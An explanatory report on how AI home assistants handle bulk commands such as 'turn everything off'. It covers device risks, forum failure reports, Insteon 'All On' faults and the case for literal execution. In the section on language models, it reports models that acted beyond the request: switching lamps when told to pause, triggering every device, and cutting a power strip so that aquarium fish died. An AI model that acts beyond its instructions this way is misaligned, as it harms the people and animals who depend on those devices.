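# How AI agents should handle commands such as "turn everything off" when some devices matter far more than others

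## What a bulk command leaves open, and why devices differ

A smart home is a house or flat in which software can switch the lamps, plugs, locks and appliances, usually at a spoken or typed request. Older assistants matched the request against a fixed list of phrases. Many assistants now pass it to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. This makes them AI agents, which act on devices or software for a person as well as answering questions. Such an agent can work from very loose wording. In an example from Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, a person says "It's dark in this room" and Alexa adjusts the lights.

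A bulk command is one instruction addressed to many devices at once, such as "turn everything off", which people say when they leave the house or go to bed. The command is underspecified, meaning that the agent must settle some details before it can act, such as which devices the speaker has in mind. In a house with nothing but lamps, the agent can guess, and few people will mind if it guesses wrong. If the house also has a freezer, an internet router and a machine that supplies someone with oxygen, a wrong guess may do almost no harm or may kill someone, depending on the device.

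### How a sentence becomes a set of instructions

Home Assistant, free software that people run at home to control devices from many manufacturers, is the easiest system to follow step by step because its code is public. The owner first chooses which devices to expose, or make available, to its voice assistant, Assist. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* states that no device is exposed by default and that Assist can control only exposed devices. This is meant to prevent people from accidentally operating locks and garage doors by voice, according to Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist*. The developers also advise owners to expose as few devices as they can, because a long list slows the matching and raises the cost of each request to a language model.

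When a request arrives, one version of Home Assistant's public code gives the language model a list of exposed devices, with each one's names, type, current state, room and a few other attributes. The model then calls a tool, a function it can trigger by name, and fills in fields to select the targets. The tool for switching devices off is HassTurnOff. Home Assistant's *Built-in intents* lists its fields as device name, room, floor, device type and a finer device class, all optional. "Kitchen" plus "light" selects the kitchen lights, and the software sends an instruction to each matching device. Without a language model, the software interprets commands more rigidly. Home Assistant's *Intent recognition* describes sentence templates with a blank for the room, so "turn on kitchen lights" yields the action and the word "kitchen".

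None of those fields means "everything". The combinations that Home Assistant lists range from a single named lamp to all the devices in one room or all sensors of one kind. A model that receives "turn everything off" therefore has to build the command room by room, type by type or device by device, and its choices determine which devices the command covers.

Google's system works similarly. Google's *Intents* describes a SYNC message that fetches a user's list of devices, a QUERY message that fetches their states, and an EXECUTE message that carries the action and the devices to act on. Google's *action.devices.EXECUTE* explains that one EXECUTE message can hold several commands for several devices. The devices may still receive those commands one at a time. According to *Using groups in Alexa smart home*, a post on the forum of the controller maker Universal Devices, Alexa sends a separate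 command for each member of a group, and the devices in a large group turn off one after another. A bulk command is therefore many actions, and it can stop halfway.

### Three gaps: scope, exceptions and the meaning of "off"

The scope of a command is the set of devices that an agent takes it to cover. "Everything" might mean everything in this room, in this home, or in every home on the account, which for some people includes a holiday flat or a parent's house. Makers set a default for commands that don't specify a scope. Home Assistant's developers tell the model which room the request came from and instruct it to apply all generic commands to that room. Amazon's *Device Group Management REST API Reference* describes a similar default. If someone says "turn on the lights" without naming a group, the lights that turn on are those in the same group as the speaker they are talking to.

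A word like "all" can widen a command's scope. Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist* explains that for "cancel timer", Assist looks for a timer on the nearest voice device, then in the same room, then on the same floor, whereas for "cancel all timers" it cancels them on every voice device. "Turn everything off" is as generic as the first command, but "everything" suggests a scope as wide as the second. The agent also can't always work out whose room or things the speaker means, because Home Assistant cannot tell who is speaking to a standalone voice device.

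Exceptions are the devices inside the scope that the speaker would want left alone. A speaker can state them, and Google's *Control your home devices by voice* lists "Turn off all lights except for the living room" as a sample command. But speakers only state the exceptions they think of. The worrying ones are devices that run all year untouched, so hardly anyone thinks of them as switchable. Someone who says "turn everything off" at bedtime does not mean the freezer, but does not think to exclude it.

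Even when the list of devices is settled, some devices, most clearly locks, have no "off" state. Home Assistant's developers chose a meaning for locks in their prompt for language models: "Use HassTurnOn to lock and HassTurnOff to unlock a lock." The code behind the voice command also treats "off" as unlocking a lock, and as closing a garage door or valve. If the owner has exposed the front door lock to the assistant and the model counts it as part of "everything", a bedtime "turn everything off" closes the garage door and unlocks the front door.

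Home Assistant also has a more cautious way to turn everything off. *Generic turn off* describes an action that owners can build into an automation, and suggests using it for a single "everything off" when leaving home. The action skips any device whose type does not support turning off. Locks are probably among these, since the voice code has to treat them as a special case. "Everything off" can therefore unlock the front door as a voice command but leave it alone as an automation.

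The word "alarm" is also ambiguous, because it covers both burglar alarms and reminders. According to Google's help page, users can't disarm a security system by voice, but the same page lists "Cancel my medicine alarm" as a sample command. Nabu Casa, which sells Home Assistant's cloud service, lists alarm panels that can be armed and disarmed among the devices it can link to Google Assistant. An agent that counts alarms as part of "everything" might disarm the security system or cancel a reminder to take a pill.

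An agent can close any of these gaps by asking the speaker a question, but the kind of question matters. With a clarification question, the agent asks which of several meanings the speaker intended. For example, Home Assistant's prompt instructs the model to ask for a room when a person asks to turn on all devices of a specific type, unless the home has only one such device. As worded, this rule doesn't cover "turn everything off", because it applies only to turning devices on, one type at a time. A confirmation is a yes-or-no check before the agent carries out an action it has already chosen. *Home Assistant Skill*, a set of instructions for AI agents written by anotb, a member of the public, requires confirmation before the agent operates a lock, an alarm panel or a garage door.

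Asking "The whole house, or only this room?" lets the speaker choose what to turn off, but a speaker who is asked "Turn off ten devices?" may say yes after forgetting what one of them is. It is much better to name the risky device in the confirmation, but an agent can only do that if it already knows which device is risky.

### An example home

Suppose an agent can control ten devices in a household: a bedside lamp, a television, a space heater, a freezer on a smart plug, an aquarium pump, the router, a security camera, the garage door, an oven and an oxygen concentrator. The concentrator draws oxygen from room air for someone whose lungs cannot take in enough, and one member of the household sleeps with it running.

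These devices differ in consequence, which is how bad it is if the agent wrongly switches a device or wrongly leaves it alone. They also differ in time to harm, which is how long a device can stay in the wrong state before damage begins. Even when a mistake has a grave consequence, someone has time to notice and correct it if the time to harm is long, but may not if it is short.

A freezer can keep food safe for a day or more after it loses power. *Avoid Foodborne Illness During Temporary Power Outages*, on the US government site FoodSafety.gov, gives 48 hours for a full freezer and 24 for a half-full one if the door stays shut, and 4 hours for a refrigerator. *Discarding Food After a Power Outage*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, gives the same figures. Both are advice for power cuts, which people usually notice. A household whose lights still work may not realize the freezer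 is off, so it has no reason to keep the door closed. If someone gives the command while leaving for a long weekend, two days can pass before anyone opens the freezer.

Turning off an oxygen concentrator can lower a patient's blood oxygen within minutes. In *Retinal oximetry measures systemic hypoxia in central nervous system vessels*, Eliasdottir, Bragason and colleagues (2017) took patients with severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease off their prescribed oxygen. In the ten patients with complete readings, mean oxygen saturation at the finger fell from 93.7% to 90.6% after ten minutes of breathing ordinary air. Doctors generally prescribe long-term oxygen to people whose saturation is below 90%, so the average fell most of the way to that threshold in ten minutes. Twenty minutes of oxygen restored the earlier level.

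These were also the sturdier patients. They were awake, seated and stable, and none had a history of heart failure. Clinicians had judged each able to manage 15 minutes without oxygen. The measurement indicates how soon oxygen levels start to fall, but it doesn't give a safe limit for a frailer person who is asleep, who might do worse.

Medical guidance recommends planning for the loss of an oxygen concentrator. CHEST's *Complete Guide to Oxygen Therapy*, from the American College of Chest Physicians, warns patients not to stop using oxygen before speaking to a physician, and mentions backup cylinders for power cuts. Smith (2022), in *Contingency planning for Power Outages*, written for the Scottish health board NHS Highland, says a backup cylinder lasts roughly 10 to 20 hours and asks what the plan is if the person cannot connect it alone. ASPR TRACIE, a US health department information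 service, notes that people on home oxygen often go to health care facilities during outages to charge their concentrators. These remedies all depend on someone being awake and knowing that the machine has stopped.

In the table, the freezer and concentrator times come from the sources above. The other times are rough judgements about ordinary household use.

| Device | Harm if wrongly switched off | Harm if wrongly left on or switched on | Time to harm |
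|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside lamp | Someone gropes for a switch | A little wasted electricity, poor sleep | None that matters |
| Television | An interrupted programme | Noise, wasted electricity | None that matters |
| Space heater | A cold room, serious for a baby or a frail person in winter | Fire, if bedding or curtains are close | Off: hours. On: unpredictable, possibly minutes |
| Freezer (smart plug) | Spoiled food, and illness if someone eats it | None; it should always be on | Off: 48 hours if full, 24 if half full, door shut |
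| Aquarium pump | Fish die as oxygen in the water runs down | None in normal use | Off: hours, depending on the tank |
| Router | No internet, and perhaps no control of other devices | Almost none | Off: immediate |
| Security camera | No record of a break-in | Footage of people who wanted privacy | Immediate either way |
| Garage door ("off" closes it, "on" opens it) | Closes on a person, pet or car; shuts someone out | Stands open to thieves | Closing: seconds. Open: minutes to hours |
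| Oven | A ruined meal | Fire or burns | Off: minutes. On: under an hour if food is inside |
| Oxygen concentrator | Falling blood oxygen, a danger to life for some users | Small, but oxygen feeds any naked flame | Off: a measurable fall within 10 minutes in stable patients |

Some devices are dangerous to switch off and others are dangerous to switch on or leave on, so an agent has no default that is always safe. Switching everything off could harm the person on oxygen, the fish and the food. But if the agent leaves alone whatever it is unsure about, the heater may run all night beside the curtains. "Turn everything on" would not harm the freezer but might start the oven in an empty kitchen. The secure setting also varies among entrances. Under Home Assistant's rules, "off" is secure for the garage door but insecure for a front-door lock.

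A smart plug is a remotely controlled switch that sits between a wall socket and an appliance. The agent can see the plug but not the appliance, so the inventory may list a freezer only as "Plug 3, switch, on, garage". Home Assistant's advice on good practice describes a similar problem with a water valve that the owner has set up as a switch. The assistant treats the valve as a switch, so a spoken request to open it fails. Some connections give the assistant even less information. Home Assistant warns that with one simple way of linking to Alexa, "everything looks like a light bulb". A request to turn off the lights might therefore turn off the freezer too.

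Safety labels on the agent's tools do not solve this problem. Home Assistant lets developers mark a tool as destructive or read-only, but the same tool, HassTurnOff, turns off both the lamp and the concentrator, so one label has to cover both. An owner can solve much of the problem by naming the plug "Freezer", at least until somebody moves the plug to another appliance.

The router matters mainly because the other nine devices may need it to receive commands. Google's troubleshooting list for voice control starts with whether the speaker and the device have power and an internet connection, and goes on to whether they share a Wi-Fi network. Once the router is off, "turn the freezer back on" may not get through. Devices that talk to a local hub over their own radio might still respond, and a person at home can press a button, but someone who gave the command from a train has neither option.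 If the agent sends the instructions one at a time and turns the router off early, the heater's instruction may never arrive, and the agent may have no way to find out.

There are four ways to handle "turn everything off" in this home. The agent can switch off every exposed device, on the ground that the owner chose both the words and the list of devices. It can switch off only what the person probably meant, perhaps the lamp and the television. It can ask the person, either before doing anything or after partial execution, which means switching off the devices that are safe or clearly meant, leaving the rest and saying so. Or the owner and the maker can keep dangerous devices out of reach beforehand, for instance with an exclusion list of devices that bulk commands may not touch.

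## Reported failures in homes

Smart home owners have posted many accounts of commands that affected too many devices, mostly on the forums of makers and hobbyists. The result is usually an annoyance, such as lights waking the children at night. None of the accounts below describes an injury to a person, or a bulk command that stopped a freezer or medical device or started an oven or space heater. In the most serious one, an Amazon engineer's fish died.

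### When "everything" means everything

In a May 2025 discussion, a Home Assistant owner recalled reading about a child who had said "Hey Google, turn on everything". The owner then repeated the phrase while telling the story at home, within earshot of a Google device, which carried out the command. Several alarms sounded and every television came on. The command also activated scenes, which are saved settings for groups of devices, and ran scripts, which are stored sequences of actions. One television switched back and forth between a games console and a streaming box about once a second.

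Nobody in the room wanted anything switched on, so asking for confirmation might have prevented this, but a better guess about which devices the owner meant would not have. The same thing can happen with other assistants. Amazon's *Safety Information for Using Smart Home Devices with Alexa* warns that anyone speaking to Alexa can operate the connected products.

The same owner warned against "turn off everything" because the phrase cut power to a rack of servers in the house, which ran through a smart plug fitted only to measure electricity use. In *Feature request* (2025), on the forum of the plug maker TP-Link, another user wanted to stop "turn off EVERYTHING" from shutting down a desktop PC on a plug that served only as a power meter. redlopa (2024), in *Auto firmware update calamity?*, described three plugs, also used as power meters, that fed two fridges and a freezer and all went off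 at 2 a.m. The cause is unknown and may have been a software update, and redlopa did not mention a bulk command. But a plug bought only as a meter still lets a voice assistant turn off a freezer connected to it.

A bulk command can also disable the software that would undo its effects. In *Make it so Siri can't disable automations*, a Home Assistant user found that "Siri, turn everything off" also turned off the home's automations, the rules that let the system act on its own. The software that linked the home to Apple's system had presented each automation to Siri as an ordinary switch. The user could not write an automation to turn the others back on, because the command would disable that one too. The solution was a filter that hid automations from Apple's system.

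Some commands turn off devices in other buildings. In August 2023, thanghungkhi (2023), who had Google Nest Mini speakers at several locations, complained that "Hey Google, turn off everything" turned off everything at all of them. In *Limited Google Assistant integration access to Homey*, a user of the Homey smart-home hub described the same problem. "Turn off all lights" reached every home on the user's Google account, including homes that belonged to other people who had invited the user to share control. The user worked around this with a second Google account that had access to only one home, but that account could not start Homey's own routines by voice. People cannot see or hear that a device in another building has stopped, so even a long delay before harm gives little protection.

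Commands for a single room can go wrong too. In *Exclude one device from Google Home*, an owner told Google to turn off all the lights in the living room, and the aquarium lights, which ran on a timer, went off with them. Google had followed the command as worded, since the aquarium lights were in the living room. Another user suggested assigning the aquarium to its own room in Google's app, which makes the command safer but the list of rooms less accurate.

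*Alexa 'killed my fish'*, a news story about complaints from Amazon employees, quotes a software engineer who was testing Alexa+ before its release. The engineer asked Alexa to turn off a light, but Alexa turned off the whole power strip, which also powered the aquarium filter, and the fish died. An agent that takes extra care only when a command includes "all" or "everything" would have missed this case, because the request was about a single light.

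### Misheard words and missing rooms

Voice assistants sometimes mistake other words for "all" or "everything". In *Random all on including opening garage door!*, an owner described a long search for why lights kept coming on at random. Some upstairs lights were named "Wall Lights", and when the owner's wife asked for them, Alexa interpreted the name as "all lights".

A Home Assistant user wrote in *Google Assistant -- Accidentally Turning Off All Lights* that Google Assistant sometimes misheard a request and turned on more than 30 lights while the family's small children slept. The user set up a routine so that "turn on all the lights" would switch on only a couple of lamps. The routine worked only for that exact phrase, and the assistant kept mishearing requests in new ways.

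A second user in that discussion had put a Google speaker in a room without any smart devices. When the speaker picked up "lights on" from the next room, it turned on every light and switch in the home. The user added a fake switch to the speaker's room so that the command would have something harmless to act on.

In several of these reports, the assistant could not identify a target and acted on the whole house instead. In *Disable "All Lights" actions?*, a Home Assistant user reported that the software misheard room names as ones that did not exist, perhaps "Gym room" for "Jim's room", and then acted on all the lights. Another person in the discussion asked for the "Hall Light", and the assistant replied that it was turning on 65 lights.

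A related bug report, *"off" triggers intent "name: HassTurnOff"*, describes a German-speaking user who said only "off", after which Home Assistant turned off every light in the house. The software had filled in only the device type, "light", so with no room to narrow the search, every light matched. Home Assistant's developers seem to have fixed this by early 2024. An agent that stopped or asked when no room was given would have avoided the mistake.

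Device makers can also change what a command means. Google Home once turned on every light in the home when someone simply said "turn on the lights." Android Authority's *Dads will be proud* (2018) reported that Google had limited the command to the room where the person was speaking, if the owner had assigned the smart speaker to a room with lights.

In September 2021, the Google Home and Nest command "turn off all the lights" began to affect only the room the user was in, according to PiunikaWeb's *Google aware of 'turn off all the lights' Home/Nest command not working* (2021). It had previously worked in every room, and one user was used to hearing "turning off 36 lights" in reply. Lamps left on waste electricity, but the same fault could start a fire if someone relies on a bulk command to turn off a heater in another room.

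The opposite fault appeared in July 2025, when some Google Home users found that a voice command for one room switched lights throughout the house. Android Authority's *'Ok Google, turn on the lights' is mysteriously broken for many users* (2025) described dozens of discussions among people who could not control their lights by voice. Some, including the article's author, got no response to commands for groups of lights. In *Google Home Voice Command Issue*, a user named asantodo reported that "turn off the lights" turned off the whole house, even after checking that every light and speaker was in the right room in Google's app. Google acknowledged the problem. Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements* reported that in March 2026 Google again limited general commands to the current room.

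People who switch assistants may have to relearn their own phrases. In *Turn off Everything*, an owner had set up Alexa to run a program for one room when it heard "turn off everything." The owner then moved to Google Home with the same setup, and Google Home responded to the phrase by announcing how many devices it was turning off.

### Language models that do more than they are asked

The Home Assistant user who complained about "Gym room" wanted to write an instruction that would stop a language model from ever switching all the lights at once. To word it correctly, the user asked the model what tools it had, and the model "ended up triggering everything, not just the lights". The user did not say which model it was or which tools it had called, so the cause is unclear. The exchange probably took place in 2025 or early 2026.

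Other Home Assistant users suggested either writing a more careful prompt, with an explicit rule against defaulting to all lights, or hiding some of the lights from the model. Neither suggestion satisfied the owner, whose housemates were often asleep or working. A prompt might fail, and hiding the bedroom lights would prevent people from intentionally switching them by voice. The owner wanted the software to reject any lighting command that had no target or had "all" as its target, regardless of the model's output.

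Two shorter reports also describe models that did more than the user asked. In a discussion of *Voice Chapter 8*, a Home Assistant announcement, a user reported telling a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to "Pause". It paused the music and also switched all the lamps in the room. That model dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so its mistake is poor evidence of how they would behave. In *Problems with lights turning on and off simultaneously*, Oscar010 described asking Google's Gemini and Google Assistant to turn on two lights, and all the lights came on.

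### Requests for a way to exempt devices

Owners have asked makers for exclusion lists for years. In *Feature request for HS110 smart plug* (2021), an owner of eight TP-Link plugs wanted to keep a couple of them off Google Assistant, but could link only all of them or none. The owner of the desktop PC made a similar request to TP-Link four years later. Homey did add an exclusion list after customers complained that its hub shared all their devices with Google. *Exclude devices from Google Assistant* explains how to set it up.

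The TP-Link and Homey customers wanted to cut the chosen devices off from the assistant. The Home Assistant user with the sleeping housemates only wanted to prevent commands from switching all the lights at once. Every light would still respond to a request that named it or its room.

### The Insteon "All On" events

In the most frightening reports, every device in a home turned on at once although nobody had asked for it. This occasionally happened in homes with Insteon, an automation system whose devices exchange messages by radio and through the house's electrical wiring. Owners called it an "All On" event. It happened in some of the many homes where a separate controller ran the system by passing commands to a modem plugged into a wall socket.

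In *All devices turn on*, a 2014 discussion, one owner reported that the garage door opened and the lawn sprinklers started. Another was at dinner with the family when all the lights and fans came on, along with the fireplace and a compressor in the garage. This owner had blamed earlier events on someone touching a switch or tripping a motion sensor, but this one made it clear that the fireplace could come on by itself in an empty house.

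In autumn 2014, an owner who posted *Glitch that turns on EVERY Insteon device??* reported at least three events that turned on every light and fan and opened two garage doors. The events also started what the owner called "my oxygenator", without saying whether it was medical equipment. If it was, this is the closest of these reports to the oxygen concentrator in the example home, although the fault turned the machine on rather than off.

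Many of the events happened at night. *All On triggering itself* describes three garage doors that opened and stayed open while the owner was lying in bed. *New PLM sending equivalent of ALL ON?*, from about 2016, describes a garage door that opened and set off the burglar alarm, waking the household around 3 a.m. Every light in the house was on.

An "off" command could spread to other devices in the same way. In *Systemwide communication issue*, paauto (2014) reported that all the house lights went off one evening and came on in the middle of the night a few days later. In *Signal errors causing devices to turn on*, from about 2017, a program that turned off some lamps at 11:30 p.m. also turned off several other devices, and both garage doors opened.

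*INSTEON Random All On Events*, a help page from the controller's maker, Universal Devices, attributes these events to colliding messages. The controller sends a command to the modem just as one or more devices are reporting to it, and the command becomes corrupted. Devices that use both radio and wiring make this more likely because they send each signal twice.

Owners worked out why a corrupted command could reach the whole house. An Insteon command to a scene includes a number that identifies the group of devices. In an example from *Garage door opens unexpectedly*, the number was 27, for a basement scene with three devices. Changing only that number to FF sends the command to every device, because FF means "all".

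Insteon messages also carry a checksum, a number calculated from the message so that the receiver can detect errors. The checksum should have exposed the damage, and kzboray, in *Please disable ALL ON in FW for 2443-222 modules*, gives the most likely reason it did not. If a command is corrupted between the controller and the modem, the modem calculates the checksum from the damaged command, and the devices receive a valid message that nobody meant to send. Corruption on the power line would have had to produce a matching checksum by chance, which is much less likely.

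kzboray, who installs Insteon systems for clients, called this the owners' best guess. Other people suspected static electricity, faulty modems, or motion sensors with low batteries. A case from June 2017 fits the collision theory well. Christopher, in *Help diagnose phantom ON event*, had a scene that turned on the garden lights at sunset. One evening ten unrelated lights and fans came on at the same moment, as security cameras confirmed, but the controller's log contained no command to any of them.

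The missing log entries made the fault harder to correct. The controller often still listed devices as off while they were running, so it did not turn them off. One owner protected the house by having the controller check the sprinklers, the hot-tub heater and two pumps every five minutes and turn them off if necessary.

The events are still relevant to spoken commands because they show that a bulk "on" can start machines that nobody is watching. kzboray feared that a fire pit would light itself or a pool pump would run dry. The events also show that a command for "every device" is dangerous when it differs only slightly from an ordinary one, even for owners who have never used it. A single wrong number turned a basement lighting command into one that opened the garage, much as one consonant separates "wall lights" from "all lights".

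Insteon's makers eventually removed the command from many devices. Michel Kohanim of Universal Devices wrote in *All On* (March 2014) that SmartHome, which sold Insteon products, was working on new modem software to reduce the problem. Owners give dates between 2014 and 2017 for the command's removal from switches and other devices. In *Unexpected behaviour with All On All Off on new 2477DS* (2016), Tim reported that four new switches ignored the controller's "All On" and "All Off" buttons, while 16 older devices still obeyed them. Another user explained that SmartLabs, the company behind Insteon, had removed the feature because it often activated by accident. Owners who still wanted to control everything at once could put all their devices in a scene, but they had to choose each one.

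In *How to test Insteon devices for All On vulnerability*, kzboray asked how to find the devices that were still at risk. Another owner pressed the same two buttons and got a similar result: the older devices responded and the newer ones did not. The command had been removed from the light switches, but in January 2024 kzboray reported that it still worked on modems, some small in-wall modules and the relays that many owners used for garage doors, where a mistake matters much more than it does with a light.

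Removing the "all on" command from devices would not stop a voice assistant from switching everything on. In *Google Assistant*, a discussion on the forum of the smart-home company SmartThings, an owner hoped to make outdoor switches ignore this command in Z-Wave, a radio system. A reply explained that Google does not use the command and instead sends a separate instruction to every device it classes as a light.

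### How far these reports can be trusted

The reports are good evidence that these failures happen, but only some of them establish the cause. The owner whose aquarium went dark after a request to turn off the living-room lights knew exactly what had happened, but other owners had to guess. *Alexa "All Lights Off" command triggers an ISY "All Lights Off"*, from around 2022, reports that "Alexa, all lights off" turned off about 200 Insteon devices, including fans and a coffee machine, and closed the main water valve. The owner had made only ten devices or scenes available to Alexa. Weeks later this was still happening a couple of times a week, and the owner suspected faulty devices and doubted that Alexa was the only trigger.

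The reports cannot show how often bulk commands fail, because people rarely post when "turn everything off" works. Amazon said that millions of people had access to Alexa+, so even hundreds of complaints could reflect a low failure rate. But many failures probably go unnoticed. kzboray pointed out that a corrupted Insteon command could just as easily have triggered any of the 146 scenes in one house, and an owner is much less likely to report a wrongly switched lamp than three open garage doors.

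The only figure for spoken commands is a guess about one house. The Home Assistant user with the sleeping housemates thought that requests turned into "all lights" about 3% of the time. At that rate, someone who gave ten lighting commands a day would switch the whole house by accident about once every three days. The errors were enough to put this user off experimenting with voice control. Insteon owners reported rates from a couple of events a week to two in about four years, but people without the problem had little reason to join the discussion.

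The absence of injuries is also weak evidence of safety. Someone whose oxygen supply failed would be more likely to contact a doctor, or a regulator such as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, than to post on a home automation forum. Many owners keep their most dangerous devices off these systems. The owner of the "oxygenator" was relieved not to have connected any space heaters or door locks, and other Insteon users advised against connecting pumps, gas valves or garage doors. This caution may have prevented some of the worst accidents, and households with newer, more capable assistants may not be as careful.

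## The case for doing what was said

Many of the failures in homes began when the assistant misheard a word or could not identify a room. These failures count against agents that guess, so they give some support to following commands literally. On this view, an agent that has correctly heard "turn everything off" should turn off every device it can control, without trying to work out which ones the speaker meant.

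### Authority and the word "everything"

People who only want the lights off can say "turn off the lights", which is just as quick. Saying "everything" instead suggests that they want more than that, and an agent that switches off only two devices out of ten ignores their choice of word. "Everything" also saves the speaker from remembering each device. A person leaving for work may have forgotten that the space heater is on, and may say "everything" to cover things like that. An agent that acts only on the devices the person probably had in mind would leave the heater running.

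The owner may also have reasons that the agent cannot see. The freezer may be empty and due for defrosting, or the house may be vacant all winter. An agent that leaves the freezer on has overruled the owner about their own property, and unless it reports this, the owner won't find out.

Some makers teach people to say "turn everything off". Aeotec's (2021) manual for its smart-home hub lists "Ok Google, turn on/off everything" as a general command, near a version for the kitchen only. The list has no warning about what might stop or start. An owner who learned the phrase there would expect the whole house to respond.

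Some instructions for language models also give universal words a special role. Both prompts in *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of smart-home agents from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, include a rule that the model must not assume a command applies to every device of the same type unless the user says something like "whole home", "entire house" or "all". The rule only restricts commands without such words, but it suggests that including them makes a difference. One of the benchmark's tasks supports this reading, because the model has to change every light when a user asks for all the lights in the home at 30% brightness.

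A model can fail the test by asking for clarification. The AI model that grades these questions may accept one about scope, including whether to leave certain devices out, but it must reject any question about a request that was already clear.

This rule supports literal execution less than it seems to. Its list of words doesn't include "everything", though the list only gives examples. More importantly, the rule is about devices of one type. The devices in "all the lights" do much the same job, while "everything" covers both a bedside lamp and an oxygen concentrator. Even for devices of one type, Home Assistant's developers want the model to ask which room the user means before it turns them all on.

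Even a command that says "all" can fail to specify which rooms it covers. *NLP Request Elucidator for Home Assistant*, a hobby project, gives the example of a user who says "Turn all lights off" and means one room, but the AI turns off every light in the house.

### A rule that people can learn and test

If an agent carries out commands literally, its owner can find out what a command does by trying it. One afternoon, the owner says "turn everything off", walks round the house and notes what has stopped. If the freezer is off, the owner has found the problem after only a few minutes without power. The result should still hold that night, provided nobody adds a device or moves a plug. The owner learns less from the same trial with an agent that infers what people mean, because it may take account of the hour or who is at home and do something different at bedtime.

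Home Assistant's developers use fixed rules where they can. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024) contrasts ordinary software, which executes the rules people give it, with language models, whose output people cannot completely trust. It suggests using a model to skip country songs, where a mistake affects only one song. According to Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025), the fixed-sentence system handles each request first by default and passes on only what it cannot understand. It can handle "Turn on the kitchen light" but might pass "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" to a language model.

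Developers can test language models too. Home Assistant's team built simulated homes to try each model on the same devices in the same states. But passing a test once is weaker evidence of what a language model will do next time, because it may respond differently to the same request. A fixed sentence that has passed should produce the same action every time until someone changes the software.

This predictability requires people to learn the right words. Home Assistant tells users to say the names of rooms and devices exactly as they appear in the system, or to set up alternative names. The owner with the sleeping housemates, in *Disable "All Lights" actions?*, had given the lights memorable names but still did not expect to remember them. A language model was appealing because it could cope with a vague description such as "the place I do work at".

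A language model is also unreliable at carrying out the command literally, because it has to assemble "everything" from rooms, device types and individual devices, and it may miss some. An owner who wants a dependable result can write a script that turns off a chosen list of devices and have Home Assistant run it in response to a set phrase. But the owner then has to go through the devices one by one, which is the work that saying "everything" was supposed to save.

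### A burning smell

Following the command literally is most attractive when someone smells burning and doesn't know where it is coming from. Asking a question takes time, and the person may already have left the room. Home Assistant's developers wrote in 2024, when language models were often slow, that they could not expect anyone to wait eight seconds for a light. Guessing which devices the person meant is also risky, because the agent may leave on the appliance that is burning.

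Safety advice for electrical faults and fires resembles a command to turn everything off. *What to do if you think there's a problem with your electrics*, a guide for residents from the housing association Orbit, recommends turning off the power at the main switch and then reporting the fault if there is a burning smell or smoke marks at a socket or fuse board. In an electrical fire, Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service advises people to pull out the plug or switch off the power at the fuse box, if they can do so safely. The main switch cuts power to everything, including the freezer and the oxygen concentrator.

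Suppose this happens at night in the example home, and the agent turns off all ten devices. Turning off the oven and the space heater helps most, because both produce heat and either could be the source. The television could also be the source, and nobody needs it. Even the freezer is worth turning off, since it might be at fault and its food will keep for a day or two. The fish can survive for hours without the pump. For these devices, following the command literally is better than interpreting it cautiously, as long as someone remembers to restart the freezer and the pump.

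Turning off the other devices can cause problems in a fire. With the lamp off, people have to find their way out in the dark. "Off" also closes the garage door, which may be the way out. Without the camera, someone outside cannot check whether a room is filling with smoke. If the router shuts down before the command reaches the heater, the heater may stay on. Losing the router also disables a home phone that runs over the internet, when someone needs to call the fire service. Under Home Assistant's rules, a front-door lock would unlock if the household had exposed one, which is alarming at an ordinary bedtime but useful in a fire.

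The oxygen concentrator is harder to judge. It might be the source of the smell, and oxygen makes a fire burn faster, so there is good reason to turn it off. But the person using it is asleep and needs someone to wake them, bring a backup cylinder and help them out of the house, which won't happen if the agent only turns the machine off.

A command to an agent also does less than the main switch. A smart plug cuts the current to its appliance but leaves the socket and the wiring in the wall live. If the fault is in either of those, as it may be in Orbit's example, the danger remains even when all ten devices are off. Amazon advises people to confirm after each request that the device has done what they asked, but nobody should stay in a burning house to check. The command is most useful to someone who can't reach the fuse board, such as a person who can't manage the stairs or an owner away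 from home whose neighbour has phoned about smoke.

If the smell is gas, obeying the command literally is wrong for every device. Manchester City Council's *Gas or petrol* passes on advice to turn off the supply at the meter if possible, open doors and windows if the smell is strong indoors, and not switch anything electrical on or off. Even a light switch could set off an explosion. "Turn everything off" is a natural thing to shout in this situation, and an agent that obeyed would operate ten devices, some through switches that might spark, and close the garage door when the house needs air. The agent cannot smell, so it may have no way to tell a gas leak from a burning cable.

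If the person says "I can smell gas, turn everything off", the agent should leave every switch alone and explain why. Even a committed supporter of literal execution would probably agree. But anyone who accepts this exception must also accept that an agent should sometimes disobey a clear command because of its consequences.

Emergencies are rare, and most people who say "turn everything off" are going to bed or leaving the house. Someone running for a train benefits when the oven and heater go off and the garage door closes. But the same command also turns off the camera just as the house empties, and the freezer for the whole trip. The Manchester fire service advises people to turn off appliances at bedtime unless they are designed to be left on, like freezers.

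### Devices the speaker forgot, and devices other people need

An owner might give the command at bedtime, having forgotten that the freezer is on a smart plug. One defence of turning it off anyway is that people can agree to a whole category without remembering everything in it. A host who tells a guest to help themselves to anything in the fridge has offered the cheese at the back, even if the host forgot it was there. But if there is insulin next to the cheese, neither of them would think the offer included it.

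The owner had forgotten both the heater and the freezer. If reminded of both, they would be glad that the heater was off and annoyed that the freezer was. An agent that follows only the word "everything" cannot treat the two differently. Some owners might still accept that food will occasionally spoil in return for a command that always turns off the heater, which is reasonable only if they know they are making that choice.

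The claim that people have made this choice is much weaker when they don't know the device is there. A landlord, a partner or a visiting carer may have installed and connected the plug, so the speaker's "everything" refers to a list that somebody else drew up. Even a speaker who tested the command carefully in spring may not know what it does in autumn, because someone may have added a device since.

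The argument from authority is weakest when another member of the household depends on the device. An owner is free to risk the food in the freezer, but not to accept the risk of a night without oxygen on someone else's behalf, even if the owner bought the concentrator and pays for its electricity. The person who would suffer is asleep in another room and may not hear the command, let alone object. Housemates who need light to work, or darkness to sleep, have a weaker claim of the same kind.

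The speaker may not be the owner, since many assistants will also obey a guest or a child. AI companies have faced a related problem with chatbots. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "Chain of Command" for deciding whose instructions a model should follow. A household could have similar rules that let a babysitter turn off the lamps and the television but not medical equipment. The agent would then need to know who was speaking, and not every assistant can tell.

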